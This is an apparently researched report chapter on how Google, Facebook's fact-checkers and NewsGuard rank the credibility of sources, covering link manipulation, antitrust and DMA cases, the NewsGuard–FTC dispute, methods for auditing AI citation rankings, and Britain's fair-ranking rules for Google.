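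Brin and Page explain the score by imagining someone who clicks on links at random. At each step, this surfer follows a link on the current page with probability d, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there. On a web of N pages, where L(q) is the number of links on page q, the score of page p is:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

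The sum covers every page q that links to p.

Suppose the whole web is three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Each page gets 0.15/3, or 0.05, from the random jumps, and the rest from links:

- PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)
- PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2
- PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × (PR(A)/2 + PR(B))

Each score depends on the others, so a computer starts by giving every page a score of one third and recalculates until the scores stop changing. They settle at 0.388 for A, 0.215 for B and 0.397 for C. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores far higher because its link comes from C, which has the highest score and links only to A. B's link comes from A, and B gets half of what A passes on.

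Google could now estimate a page's authority without anyone at the company reading it. The method relied on people linking to pages because they found them useful, and that became less true once a high position was worth money. If B pays C for a link, the scores change as follows:

| Page | Before | After C sells B a link |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.388 | 0.234 |
| B | 0.215 | 0.333 |
| C | 0.397 | 0.433 |

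B overtakes A, although no page has become more useful. On this tiny web, even C, the seller, gains, because B passes its new score on to C.

In *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), Page, Brin and colleagues wrongly expected the cost of paid links to keep the problem under control. The New York Times' *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* (2011) reported that the retailer J.C. Penney had come first for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding" for months, helped by paid links on about 2,000 pages, many on unrelated sites. The retailer denied knowing about the links. After the newspaper asked Google about them, Google demoted J.C. Penney by hand, and the retailer's ranking for one kind of luggage fell from first to 71st within two hours. In 2012 Google began demoting sites for link schemes automatically.

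### What quality raters control

Links did not show whether a page was accurate, so Google also relied on human judgement. It pays about 16,000 outside quality raters to grade search results under guidelines that it first published in full in 2015. They assess a page's experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, and Google considers trust the most important. It added experience in December 2022 to cover people who have used a product or been to a place. Raters also look up what independent sources have written about a website, but Google instructs them not to mark a small organisation down merely because nobody has written about it.

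A rater cannot raise or lower a page. Google uses raters' grades to compare its current rankings with a proposed change, and its staff decide whether to adopt the change. The company therefore says that ratings do not directly affect a site's position. That is true of any single rating, but one of Google's ranking models, RankEmbed, was trained partly on raters' scores, according to Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 opinion in the American monopoly case against Google. Together, raters therefore influence both which changes Google makes and what some of its models learn. Google keeps most of this power because it writes the guidelines.

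In December 2016, journalists pointed out that the top result for "did the Holocaust happen" was a page from Stormfront, a neo-Nazi website. In April 2017, Google said that about 0.25% of daily queries returned offensive or clearly misleading content. It gave raters more examples of pages to grade poorly, including hoaxes and unsupported conspiracy theories, and adjusted its ranking to favour more authoritative pages.

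The World Socialist Web Site said its traffic from Google fell by about two-thirds over the next few months, and accused Google of censoring the left. Google denied targeting political views. The site could measure the loss but could not find out whether the April changes had caused it. It also had no decision to appeal, because Google had changed a general rule and announced no judgement about the site.

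Google is strictest about topics it calls "Your Money or Your Life", which can affect people's health, finances or safety. In *How Google Fights Disinformation* (2019), the company says it gives more weight to signs of expertise, authoritativeness and trust for these queries. During a developing crisis, it also prefers authoritative pages to pages that are newer or match the query's exact words. This preference is sensible for a parent looking up a child's fever, but it could have buried Flint residents' complaints about their water.

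Much of what outsiders know about the rest of the ranking process came out by accident or in court. In May 2024, the search marketing specialists Rand Fishkin and Michael King published analyses of about 2,500 pages of internal Google documentation that had leaked onto the web. The documents list more than 14,000 attributes, including one called "siteAuthority" and several that record clicks. Google representatives had repeatedly played down the role of site authority and clicks in ranking.

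Google confirmed that the leaked documents were genuine, but warned against drawing conclusions from material that might be outdated, incomplete or out of context. The warning was self-interested but fair, because a database field shows that Google could store a piece of information, but not whether its ranking used that information or how much weight it gave it. The evidence on clicks is much stronger because it does not depend on the leak. Pandu Nayak, a senior Google search executive, had already testified in 2023 that a system called Navboost used 13 months of click data.

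### News results before AI answers

Well before Google wrote its own answers to queries, Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019) found that it concentrated attention on a few news outlets. For *Search as News Curator*, they recorded the Top Stories box, a row of news links near the top of the results, for more than 200 queries in late 2017. Of the 678 outlets that appeared, 20 accounted for more than half of the appearances. CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post together accounted for 23%.

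If those three had equal shares, they would add about 176 points to the HHI. In IPPR's later test of British news, the leading brand alone added at least 729 points for every AI tool. This comparison is rough because the two studies cover different countries and kinds of query, but it shows a difference in the same direction as Nielsen's.

For *Auditing Local News Presence on Google News*, Fischer, Jaidka and Lelkes (2020) collected about 12 million results from searches set in every American county. They found that national outlets dominated unless the search was about a local topic, and that local outlets were no more likely to appear in counties that had more of them. A question about a town's incinerator is clearly local, so the resident's newspaper might have done fairly well.

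Neither audit shows that Google treated anyone unfairly, since national outlets publish more articles and people search for them more often. *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics* (The Economist, 2019) found no clear political bias after accounting for outlets' popularity and accuracy ratings.

### Search King's visible score

In 2002 an Oklahoma company called Search King began arranging paid links on other companies' websites, at prices that depended partly on each site's PageRank. Anyone could look up a rounded version of that score, from 0 to 10, on Google's toolbar. Soon after Search King began arranging the links, its own score fell from 8 to 4.

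Search King sued Google in October 2002. Google acknowledged in the case that it had lowered Search King's PageRank score on purpose. The court dismissed the lawsuit in May 2003 because it considered PageRank a protected opinion, so Search King got no redress.

Google probably had a good reason to demote Search King, which was selling the kind of link that corrupted PageRank. Unlike later complainants, Search King could see its score drop. Google stopped publishing these scores in 2016, which made it harder for link sellers to set prices but also removed one of the few ways an honest site could learn how Google rated it.

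### Fifteen years over shopping results

Foundem, a British price comparison site, almost disappeared from Google's ordinary results in June 2006. Its founders, Shivaun and Adam Raff, got no explanation. They could tell something was wrong at Google because Foundem still ranked well on rival search engines. Competition therefore helped them detect the demotion but not reverse it, since most of their potential customers used Google.

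The comparison shopping site Foundem complained to the European Commission about Google in November 2009. In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service. Google showed its service in a prominent box and exempted it from the algorithms that could demote rivals. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four on average, while the ten results on the first page got about 95% of all clicks. The Commission examined 5.2 terabytes of search results from about 1.7 billion queries, far more than any website owner could have collected.

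The US Federal Trade Commission reached a different conclusion about similar complaints. It closed its inquiry in January 2013, finding that Google could plausibly justify the changes as improvements for users. Grimmelmann would point out that a comparison site can be a nuisance to someone who wants to go straight to a shop. The European case depended on Google's failure to apply the same standard to itself.

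Google lost its final appeal in September 2024, almost 15 years after the complaint and 18 years after the demotion. Foundem had closed in 2016. The main change to the results came in 2017, when Google began letting rival comparison services bid for places in its shopping box, which made them more visible but required them to pay.

The dispute continued under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which has applied to Google since March 2024 and forbids the largest platforms to rank their own services more favourably than similar ones. The European Commission found in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) that Google was still doing so for comparison shopping, flights, hotels, maps and several other services. The fine was €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Rijo's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU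 search decision* (2026). The Commission took 28 months from opening this case to deciding it, compared with more than seven years from Foundem's complaint to the first fine.

Google had 60 days to comply, although the Commission already saw "substantial progress" in changes it was testing (Law Society Gazette, 2026, *Google fined €890 million for DMA breaches*). In September, Google changed its European results and told Reuters that this was the largest reduction in quality in its history (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Says EU DMA Changes Resulted In Largest Reduction In Search Quality*). That would support Grimmelmann's prediction that regulating rankings makes them worse for users. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, points out that every figure behind Google's claim came from Google. Independent researchers could test the claim by giving people the old and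 new results without saying which was which, and measuring how quickly they found what they wanted.

### Paid pages under trusted names

Google's "site reputation abuse" policy of March 2024 dealt with a newer version of the trade in links. An advertiser pays to publish a page on a respected website, rather than buying a link from it, and the page ranks well because of the site's reputation. *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), by ITIF, an American think tank critical of the EU's intervention, gives the example of a medical website that hosts a page promoting online casinos. Google's reviewers could demote the affected part of a site by hand, which the company calls a manual action.

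The policy also affected newspapers that earned money from discount codes and sponsored reviews. In November 2024 Google tightened it so that a publisher's editorial involvement was no longer a defence. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) describes how news sites disappeared from the top German results for a search for Zalando discount codes in January 2025. The Irish Examiner's *EU investigates Google over 'demoting' commercial content from news media* reports that European officials later found Google had ranked some commercial content so low that it was effectively invisible. Their investigation did not cover how Google ranked the newspapers' reporting.

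The Commission opened its inquiry on 13 November 2025. *Google drops parasite SEO penalties in Europe under Commission mandate* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google called the inquiry misguided and that a German court had found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied. But a breach of the Digital Markets Act can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, and Google offered changes in May 2026.

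On 30 August, under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), these manual actions stopped affecting searches made in the European Economic Area. They still apply everywhere else, so the same page can rank differently in Paris and New York. Google also promised to lift its earlier European penalties. European publishers got relief about 19 months after the first German demotions, far sooner than Foundem's rivals did.

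A Commission spokesman overstated the change when he welcomed the "repeal" of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers", in remarks reported by Reuters. Google may still separate a commercial section from the rest of a European newspaper's site, so that the section gradually stops benefiting from the newspaper's reputation. Rijo observes in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026) that a separated page may end up about as low as a demoted one. This seems fair to readers, since a newspaper's record of accurate reporting is no evidence that its casino reviews are honest.

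Publishers can learn more about a manual action than Foundem could about its lost ranking, because Google notifies the site's owner, who can ask for reconsideration. Google has also promised European sites faster replies, fuller reasons and a form of independent dispute resolution, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026). But Google's announcement doesn't mention a notice for separation, so a publisher whose discount page gradually falls in the rankings may find that harder to challenge than the manual action that separation replaced.

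### Whether users leave

The American monopoly case is the most direct test of Volokh and Falk's claim that a rival is one click away. The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020 over its practice of paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. The payments came to more than $26 billion a year, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*. In August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

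Mehta found that Google had the industry's best search engine, but that defaults strongly affected which one people used. Google handled about 90% of American searches, while on Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, Bing handled about 80%. Some of that gap may reflect who uses Edge, but it is hard to explain if everyone chose the search engine with the best results.

In 2020 Google studied what would happen if it made its search results significantly worse, and concluded that it would not lose search revenue. This suggests that the company had little to fear from users leaving over quality, though it doesn't show that Google actually made its results worse.

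In an experiment reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025), few Google users switched when the researchers simply made them choose a search engine. But when the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third preferred to stay with it afterwards. Many people evidently stick with Google without knowing how good the alternative is. The other two-thirds wanted to go back, which fits Google's argument, quoted in MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, that it won "fair and square".

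Mehta's remedies, which last six years, bar exclusive deals and require Google to share some search data with competitors, but let it keep its Chrome browser and still pay to be the default search engine. Mehta was cautious partly because AI companies had become serious competitors during the case. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reports that the remedies took effect in February 2026, but that by May Google had not had to hand over any data because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies qualified. Google has appealed against the whole ruling, while the government wants a ban on payments for default status. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that in October both sides asked the appeals court to hear them as soon as 9 December.

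None of this gives a demoted website any redress. The case concerned how Google reached its users, not how it ranked pages, though the trial revealed what Navboost does. Competition seems to have given Google good reasons to keep its results useful in general, but the record contains little sign that competition protected particular sources from unfair treatment. Foundem's rivals gained ground because a regulator intervened, and journalists prompted Google to deal with J.C. Penney and Stormfront.

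### What carries over to AI answers

People already try to manipulate AI answers, as they did with link-based rankings. Khan and colleagues found that AI models favor familiar outlets, which makes a respected host an obvious target. A casino advertiser who rents a page on a newspaper's website could benefit from that preference. Even if Google separates the page from the rest of the site in its search results, that would not necessarily change how another company's model rates the newspaper.

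Defaults matter too, since Google shows its AI summaries to people who only meant to search. Regulators have started to take this into account. Mehta's remedies cover some generative AI products, and the US Department of Justice defends their inclusion against Google's appeal in its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). Rijo's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026) reports that in Europe, AI chatbots as well as rival search engines can get Google's search data. This data may help new rankers compete, but it could also teach them Google's preferences, because people can click only on pages that Google has shown them.

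European rules on ranking have not adapted to AI summaries to the same extent. The July 2026 decision against Google does not cover AI Overviews. *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries* (Sinico, 2025) describes a separate inquiry into whether Google pays publishers enough for the content in its summaries and gives them a fair way to opt out. The inquiry would not help a publisher that wants to appear in the summaries but never does.

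Detecting a demotion is also harder in AI search. Foundem could look up its position on Google and compare it with its position elsewhere, but an AI answer doesn't list lower-ranked sites, and its sources can change each time someone asks. Suppose an assistant used to cite the residents' campaign in 30% of its answers about the incinerator and now cites it in 15%. If the campaign had asked 20 times before the change and 20 times after, it might have counted six citations and then three, which could easily be chance. With 200 questions each time, it would expect about 60 and then 30, which would be hard to dismiss as chance. But the campaign would have had to start counting before it had any reason to suspect a problem.

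The campaign would then need someone to complain to. Google can notify a publisher of a manual action because a reviewer has made a decision about that publisher's site. If a model learned in training to give little weight to small campaign groups, nobody made a decision about this particular group, so there is no decision to notify it of. Redress as fast as the German publishers got would still take 19 months, and the regulator could issue the incinerator's permit long before then.

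## What disputes over fact-checkers and news raters show

When Foundem dropped out of Google's results, it got no notice or reason and had nobody in particular to appeal to. Facebook's fact-checking programme, which began in December 2016, gave people whose posts it demoted notice, a reason and someone to appeal to. It still ended in the United States after eight years, with Facebook's founder calling the checkers biased. This suggests that secrecy is not the main reason judges of credibility lose public acceptance.

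### How Facebook's programme worked

Facebook paid outside organisations to judge what was true because it did not want to decide for itself. It chose them from fact-checkers certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida. The network required checkers to be nonpartisan, to disclose their sources, funding and methods, and to correct their mistakes openly. Facebook's American partners included PolitiFact, USA Today and Check Your Fact, which belongs to the conservative Daily Caller.

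Checkers chose posts from a queue that Facebook compiled, or found their own. They published an article explaining their verdict and entered a rating. Facebook severely demoted posts rated "false" and demoted "partly false" posts less. For "missing context," it mostly added a label and a link to the checker's article. Its software then looked for copies of the post and treated them the same way. The company said in 2018 that a "false" rating cut a story's future views by about 80% on average. Facebook could also demote all posts from accounts that repeatedly shared false stories. Politicians' own posts were exempt.

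The fact-checker gave the verdict, and Facebook set the penalty. Publishers who disagreed had to appeal to the fact-checker that had rated them, and Facebook normally left the decision to that fact-checker.

### The BMJ's complaint

In November 2021 the BMJ, a British medical journal, published an investigation into Ventavia, a company that ran a few of the sites in Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial. A former employee, Brook Jackson, alleged that the company had falsified data, used poorly trained vaccinators and been slow to follow up side effects. Readers soon reported that Facebook was labelling the article "missing context". Facebook also warned some of them that people who repeatedly shared false information might have their posts demoted.

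Lead Stories, the American fact-checker that issued the rating, was worried about what readers would conclude from the article. Ventavia had handled only about 1,000 of the trial's 44,000 participants, and opponents of vaccination were sharing the article as if it discredited the whole trial. In an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the BMJ's editors called the fact-check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible". They complained that Lead Stories had found no factual errors, had called the journal a "news blog", and had put "hoax-alert" in the fact-check's web address.

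Lead Stories stood by its rating and pointed out that Facebook had written the warnings to readers. Facebook left the rating to Lead Stories. The BMJ could complain to both organisations, but neither took responsibility for the whole decision.

Lead Stories had a point, since an accurate article can mislead people who see only its headline. But the label was on the journal's article rather than on the exaggerations, and a warning about false information was misleading when nobody had shown that anything in the article was false. The BMJ could at least read the case against it and respond publicly.

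### Labels as opinions

Some publishers sued, including the television journalist John Stossel, who brought a case in 2021 over labels on two of his videos about climate change. Facebook's parent company, Meta, argued that the labels were protected opinion, and a federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2022. "Missing context" is a judgement about what readers need to know, and such a judgement can rest on accurate facts, so critics misread the law when they treated Meta's argument as an admission that fact-checks weren't factual. Still, the argument was awkward for a company that presented the labels to users as fact-checks.

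News raters have used the same defence. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low score from NewsGuard, sued the company in 2023. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a later case, says a federal court in New York dismissed the suit in March 2025 because the ratings were protected editorial opinion. As in Search King's failed lawsuit against Google, the court did not have to decide whether the rating was fair.

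### Why Meta ended the programme

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. He said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that their biases showed in what they chose to check and how. Meta replaced them with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate the corrections.

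The checkers answered that they had never removed or demoted a post, since Meta controlled all the penalties. The timing suggests another motive, because Donald Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, was about to return to the presidency. Trump said "Probably" when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to his threats.

Zuckerberg was right that many Americans distrusted fact-checkers. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tended to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats. It is harder to establish whether the checkers were biased, because a checker who treats both parties alike can still look biased. If one party's supporters share 30 false stories and the other's share 10, a checker who catches half of each will label 15 from the first group and 5 from the second.

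*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found something similar on Twitter. Accounts that had used a pro-Trump hashtag in 2020 were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those that had used a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the quality. Unequal penalties are therefore poor evidence of bias. The study doesn't show that Facebook's fact-checkers are unbiased, though, because nobody has a list of all the claims they could have checked and didn't.

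The labels seem to have worked better than their reputation suggests. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments with about 14,000 Americans. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were about 13% and 17%. The experiments measured reactions to labelled headlines, and most false posts on Facebook never got a label. Still, the programme lost political support without any good evidence that its labels had stopped working. Meta could end it with a single announcement because Meta had always controlled how the checkers' ratings affected posts.

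### How NewsGuard became a target

NewsGuard depends less on any one platform because it sells its ratings to many customers. It told the court that it had rated 38,742 news sources, including 12,765 websites. Each score comes with a "Nutrition Label" that explains how the site did on NewsGuard's nine criteria, so a site with a low score can at least find out which criteria it failed and how to earn the points back. Publishers can respond before a rating appears, and NewsGuard prints relevant comments. It says that more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with it.

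The scores matter to publishers largely because of advertising. The average automated campaign places ads on 44,000 websites, too many for any advertiser to inspect, so some brands and agencies use ratings to avoid sites that might embarrass them. A low score can therefore cost a publisher advertising revenue even if its readers never see the score.

Newsmax, a conservative cable channel and website that NewsGuard scores low, began accusing NewsGuard of bias in 2022 and lobbied Republicans in Congress to investigate it. NewsGuard replies that it scores Fox News above MSNBC, and the conservative Washington Examiner above the liberal Daily Beast. It suspects that Newsmax resented losing advertisers to better-rated conservative rivals. The two comparisons show that NewsGuard doesn't mark down every conservative outlet, but NewsGuard chose them, and its ratings could still be biased against conservative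 outlets on average.

Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, took the same side as Newsmax. In November 2024 he wrote on X that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. President Trump made him chairman in January 2025. On 20 May the Commission sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. Its 31 parts covered the company's ratings, methods, finances and customers since 2018. NewsGuard handed over 41,183 pages but objected to the rest of the demand.

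The advertising group Omnicom needed the FTC's approval to buy a rival, Interpublic. The draft terms of June 2025 barred the merged company from directing advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax objected that Omnicom could still use NewsGuard. In September the FTC widened the definition of such viewpoints to include, according to Marketing Dive, views on "the veracity of news reporting" and on whether an outlet followed journalistic standards set by third parties. The FTC left an exception for advertisers who expressly ask for such screening. NewsGuard calls the condition a blacklist and says a long-standing client declined to renew its contract soon afterwards.

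NewsGuard asked the Commission to cancel the demand in January 2026 and sued on 6 February. The Commission refused the request in March.

### Collusion or retaliation

The Commission's argument concerns agreements among advertising agencies, and would apply even if every NewsGuard score were accurate. An agency may decide on its own to avoid a website, but competition law restricts rivals from agreeing to avoid it together. Ferguson writes in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the Commission was investigating whether agencies and advertisers had agreed to use shared lists of unsuitable publishers.

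In a later complaint against three agencies, the Commission alleges that the largest agencies worked through trade associations to create a common "Brand Safety Floor", a minimum standard for where advertisements could appear. PPC Land's *FTC sues WPP Publicis and Dentsu over brand safety collusion* describes a July 2020 message in which an executive reported that the six biggest agencies had discussed misinformation and were close to agreement. Misinformation became a category in the standard in June 2022. *FTC focus ad deal signals viewpoint suppression is a risk*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, quotes a trade association official who said that agencies "have to put competition aside" on safety.

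If the companies that place much of the world's advertising adopt one definition of misinformation, an outlet whose content fits that definition can lose income from all of them at once. This argument is worth taking seriously when assessing the risks of a few AI systems ranking credibility.

Ferguson also denies that the Commission was punishing NewsGuard. He notes that sixteen other organisations had received demands, including some that did not rate news. He regards his earlier remarks as an ordinary statement of what he wanted to investigate. He also notes that NewsGuard had not changed what it published, and that Commission staff had narrowed the demand in January. He adds that the Omnicom order can't have caused the demand, because the demand was issued first.

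NewsGuard argues that the government may not use its powers to punish opinions it dislikes, whatever law it invokes. The company points to Ferguson's public attacks, the breadth of the demand and the Newsmax letter. It says it has less than 0.1% of the market for advertisers' safety tools, which makes it an odd priority for a competition regulator. Its legal costs came to nearly 30% of what it earned from those tools. The R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, which sides with NewsGuard, relies on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not pressure third parties into suppressing speech the officials dislike.

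A similar case helped NewsGuard's argument. Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, had received a demand from the same batch. A federal judge blocked it in August 2025, finding that it was probably retaliatory. In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined in October to suspend her decision. One judge dissented, and Ferguson cites that dissent in his defence. The ruling weakens his point about the other recipients, because an investigation of seventeen organisations can still target a viewpoint if officials associate many of them with that viewpoint.

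The Omnicom condition is the hardest part of the Commission's case to defend. A ban on agreements between agencies would have dealt with collusion, but the condition also stops Omnicom from using journalistic standards on its own initiative. The Commission replies that the merger made collusion easier and that the first draft might not have prevented it. That could justify a strict rule, but it isn't a reason to treat a view about whether an outlet corrects its errors as political.

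### The settlement and the appeal

On 15 April 2026 the FTC and a group of states announced their case against the agencies Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, which settled. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reports that the terms resemble Omnicom's, including the exception for clients' own instructions. Because the agencies settled, no court tested the evidence of collusion at trial.

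Within days the Commission withdrew its demand to NewsGuard, saying the settlement had resolved the matter. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Commission presented the settlement as proof that it had not been retaliating. Gordon Crovitz, who runs NewsGuard with Steven Brill, answered that NewsGuard had no contracts with the three agencies. Each side could use that fact, since it suggests both that NewsGuard played little part in any collusion and that the settlement did not lose it any existing business.

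Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to block the Commission's actions while the lawsuit continued. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, NewsGuard's lawyer said the judge had found no proof of irreparable harm. The judge left NewsGuard free to ask again, but it appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeals judges also asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm it had suffered, at the hearing on 6 October. The appeals court appears not to have ruled by early December.

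Media Matters has declared complete victory in its own case. NewsGuard no longer faces the demand, but its market has shrunk. The FTC has since proposed a similar order for Havas, the last of the six big agencies. If that order becomes final, none of the six will be able to use NewsGuard's ratings to direct advertising unless a client asks.

### What an unstated preference avoids

Newsmax could campaign against NewsGuard because NewsGuard had a name, a published score and identifiable customers. If an AI assistant instead gave Newsmax little weight because of something it had learned in training, Newsmax would have no score to dispute, and a court would have no published statement to assess. A regulator that demanded the developer's records might find no evidence that anyone had decided to mark Newsmax down. Asking the assistant wouldn't settle the matter either, since a model's stated ratings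 of sources often differ from the weight it gives them.

The preference would be just as hard to correct if it was wrong. A site that loses NewsGuard points for hiding its owners can name them and ask for a new rating. No equivalent step would reliably change what a model had learned. Some models seem to have learned news raters' verdicts from their training data. If political pressure put NewsGuard out of business, its old scores might still influence AI answers after the explanations and the sites' right to respond were gone.

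AI companies could reasonably conclude from the NewsGuard case that it is safer not to disclose how they rank sources. A published rule that favoured outlets with a good record of corrections would resemble the journalistic standards that the Commission treats as political. If the same preference were built into a model and never published, Newsmax would probably not write to complain about it. Anyone who wants AI companies to be more open therefore has to consider what officials are allowed to do with the information. For example, a regulator could be allowed to investigate secret agreements and paid placement, but not to penalise a company for its opinion of an outlet.

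The BMJ knew who had rated its article and why, so openness alone would not have satisfied it. It needed an appeal to someone other than Lead Stories who could change both the rating and Facebook's warning. Even a fair appeal would not make a central rater popular with everyone, since NewsGuard has faced a lawsuit from the left and a campaign from the right. But people who reject a rating may still accept the way it was reached, provided they know the rating exists.

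Published ratings also help some critics more than others. The BMJ had a large readership, and Newsmax had a television channel and allies in Washington. The residents' campaign against the incinerator has no such audience or allies, so even a published score might not help it much unless the ranker had to answer its complaint.

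## Whether outsiders can audit and contest the rankings

AI companies don't publish credibility scores for the sources they use, so a newspaper that suspects an assistant ranks it unfairly has to gather its own evidence. It could commission an audit, a systematic test of a ranker by someone other than the team that built it. An audit can reveal a problem, but the newspaper also needs contestability, some way to challenge the ranking and get it changed. In 2026 Britain and the European Union each took steps to bring AI search under rules that offer limited forms of auditing and contestability.

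### Designing an audit

Auditors should write their questions before they see any answers, or they may choose questions that make the ranker look bad. The questions should also resemble what people really ask. Those in NewsGuard's audit of partisan news sites fell short of this standard because they involved the sites themselves.

The auditors then ask the assistant each question several times, from one location and in one language, using accounts with no saved history. They repeat each question because sources change from one run to the next, as Grossman and colleagues found.

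Suppose the auditors want to know how often an assistant cites the local newspaper. If the true share is p and they collect n independent answers, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is widest when p is 50%. To reduce it to five percentage points in that case, the auditors need 1.96² × 0.25/0.05², or about 384 answers, so 400 is a sensible target. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

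Those answers have to be independent, and answers to the same question usually aren't. Suppose the auditors ask 40 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question correlate at 0.5. Their 400 answers then provide only as much information as about 73 independent ones, and the margin of error is 11.5 points. Asking 200 questions twice each also produces 400 answers but reduces the margin to 6 points, so extra questions are a better use of money than extra repeats.

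Auditors can test whether a source's name matters by giving the model two conflicting texts and swapping the names attached to them, as Khan and colleagues did with news stories. If the model accepts a claim 70% of the time under a newspaper's name and 50% of the time under a residents' campaign's name, the newspaper's name raises acceptance by 20 percentage points. This only works with texts the auditors supply, because they can't change the name on a page that the assistant finds on the live web. The test therefore measures the model's source preference but misses whatever happens in retrieval.

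Comparing versions over time is harder still. With 400 independent answers from each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 takes about 770 answers from each. The web will also have changed between tests. Auditors can partly deal with this by testing both versions with live search and again with the same saved set of pages. If the answers change only when the assistant searches, the cause is probably in retrieval or on the web rather than in the model. Auditors still have to test the old version before the company withdraws it.

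Even a very good outside audit can't show which pages the system retrieved and rejected, whether someone at the company intervened, how many people received a given answer, or how the assistant's memory of a user changed that answer. Only someone with access to the company's records can find these things out.

### Britain's rules for Google

In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the regulator to impose rules of conduct on it. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 17 June 2026, contains a rule on fair ranking. The rule takes effect on 17 December 2026 and runs until October 2030. It covers unpaid results shown to people in the UK, including those inside AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style version of search.

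Google must rank these results by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". It may not consider whether a publisher advertises with Google, has another contract with it, has kept its content out of Google's AI or has used its legal rights against the company. Google must also judge its own services by the same criteria as other companies' equivalent services, although it gets up to six months' leeway when it introduces a new feature. The rule applies only to Google. A similar rule for OpenAI would forbid it to favour the Guardian in ChatGPT because of their licensing deal.

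Google also has to explain publicly how it ranks results and announce important changes in advance. It must give 30 business days' notice, about six weeks, of any change that publishers could respond to. Other changes that it can explain and that may shift rankings significantly require at least 15 business days' notice. Minor everyday adjustments require no notice. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for the rule, says Google's site reputation abuse policy would probably have needed the 30-day notice.

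A publisher that Google has manually demoted can ask for reconsideration, and the CMA expects Google to reply within 14 business days. If Google has manually removed a site from its index, it must also offer a way to settle the dispute. Several publishers wanted independent appeals in other cases too, but the CMA didn't add them.

Publishers can also report that an announced change is harming a market in which they operate. A complaint solely about one publisher's position relative to another's doesn't count. If at least 50 publishers send feedback about the same change within 30 business days of its full introduction, Google must pass the details to the CMA within another 15 business days. Google proposed the threshold of 50. Titles in the same group count separately, so a chain with 50 local papers could reach the threshold alone, while an independent paper would need 49 others to send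 feedback about the same change.

The CMA had proposed an independent audit of Google's compliance at the outset. Publishers supported the idea, and Google called it unnecessary. The final version relies instead on Google's own implementation plan and on compliance reports, which are due every six months in the first year. The CMA can still demand information, commission an expert report or open an investigation, but it will start with Google's description of its own rankings.

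The second rule, set out on 3 June in the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), lets publishers stop Google from using content it collects for search in AI training or AI answers. Most of the rule took effect in early December, but Google has until March 2027 to offer the choice page by page. The rule also bars Google from demoting publishers that opt out. The BBC should now be able to leave AI Overviews without affecting its ordinary search results, which it could not do in January.

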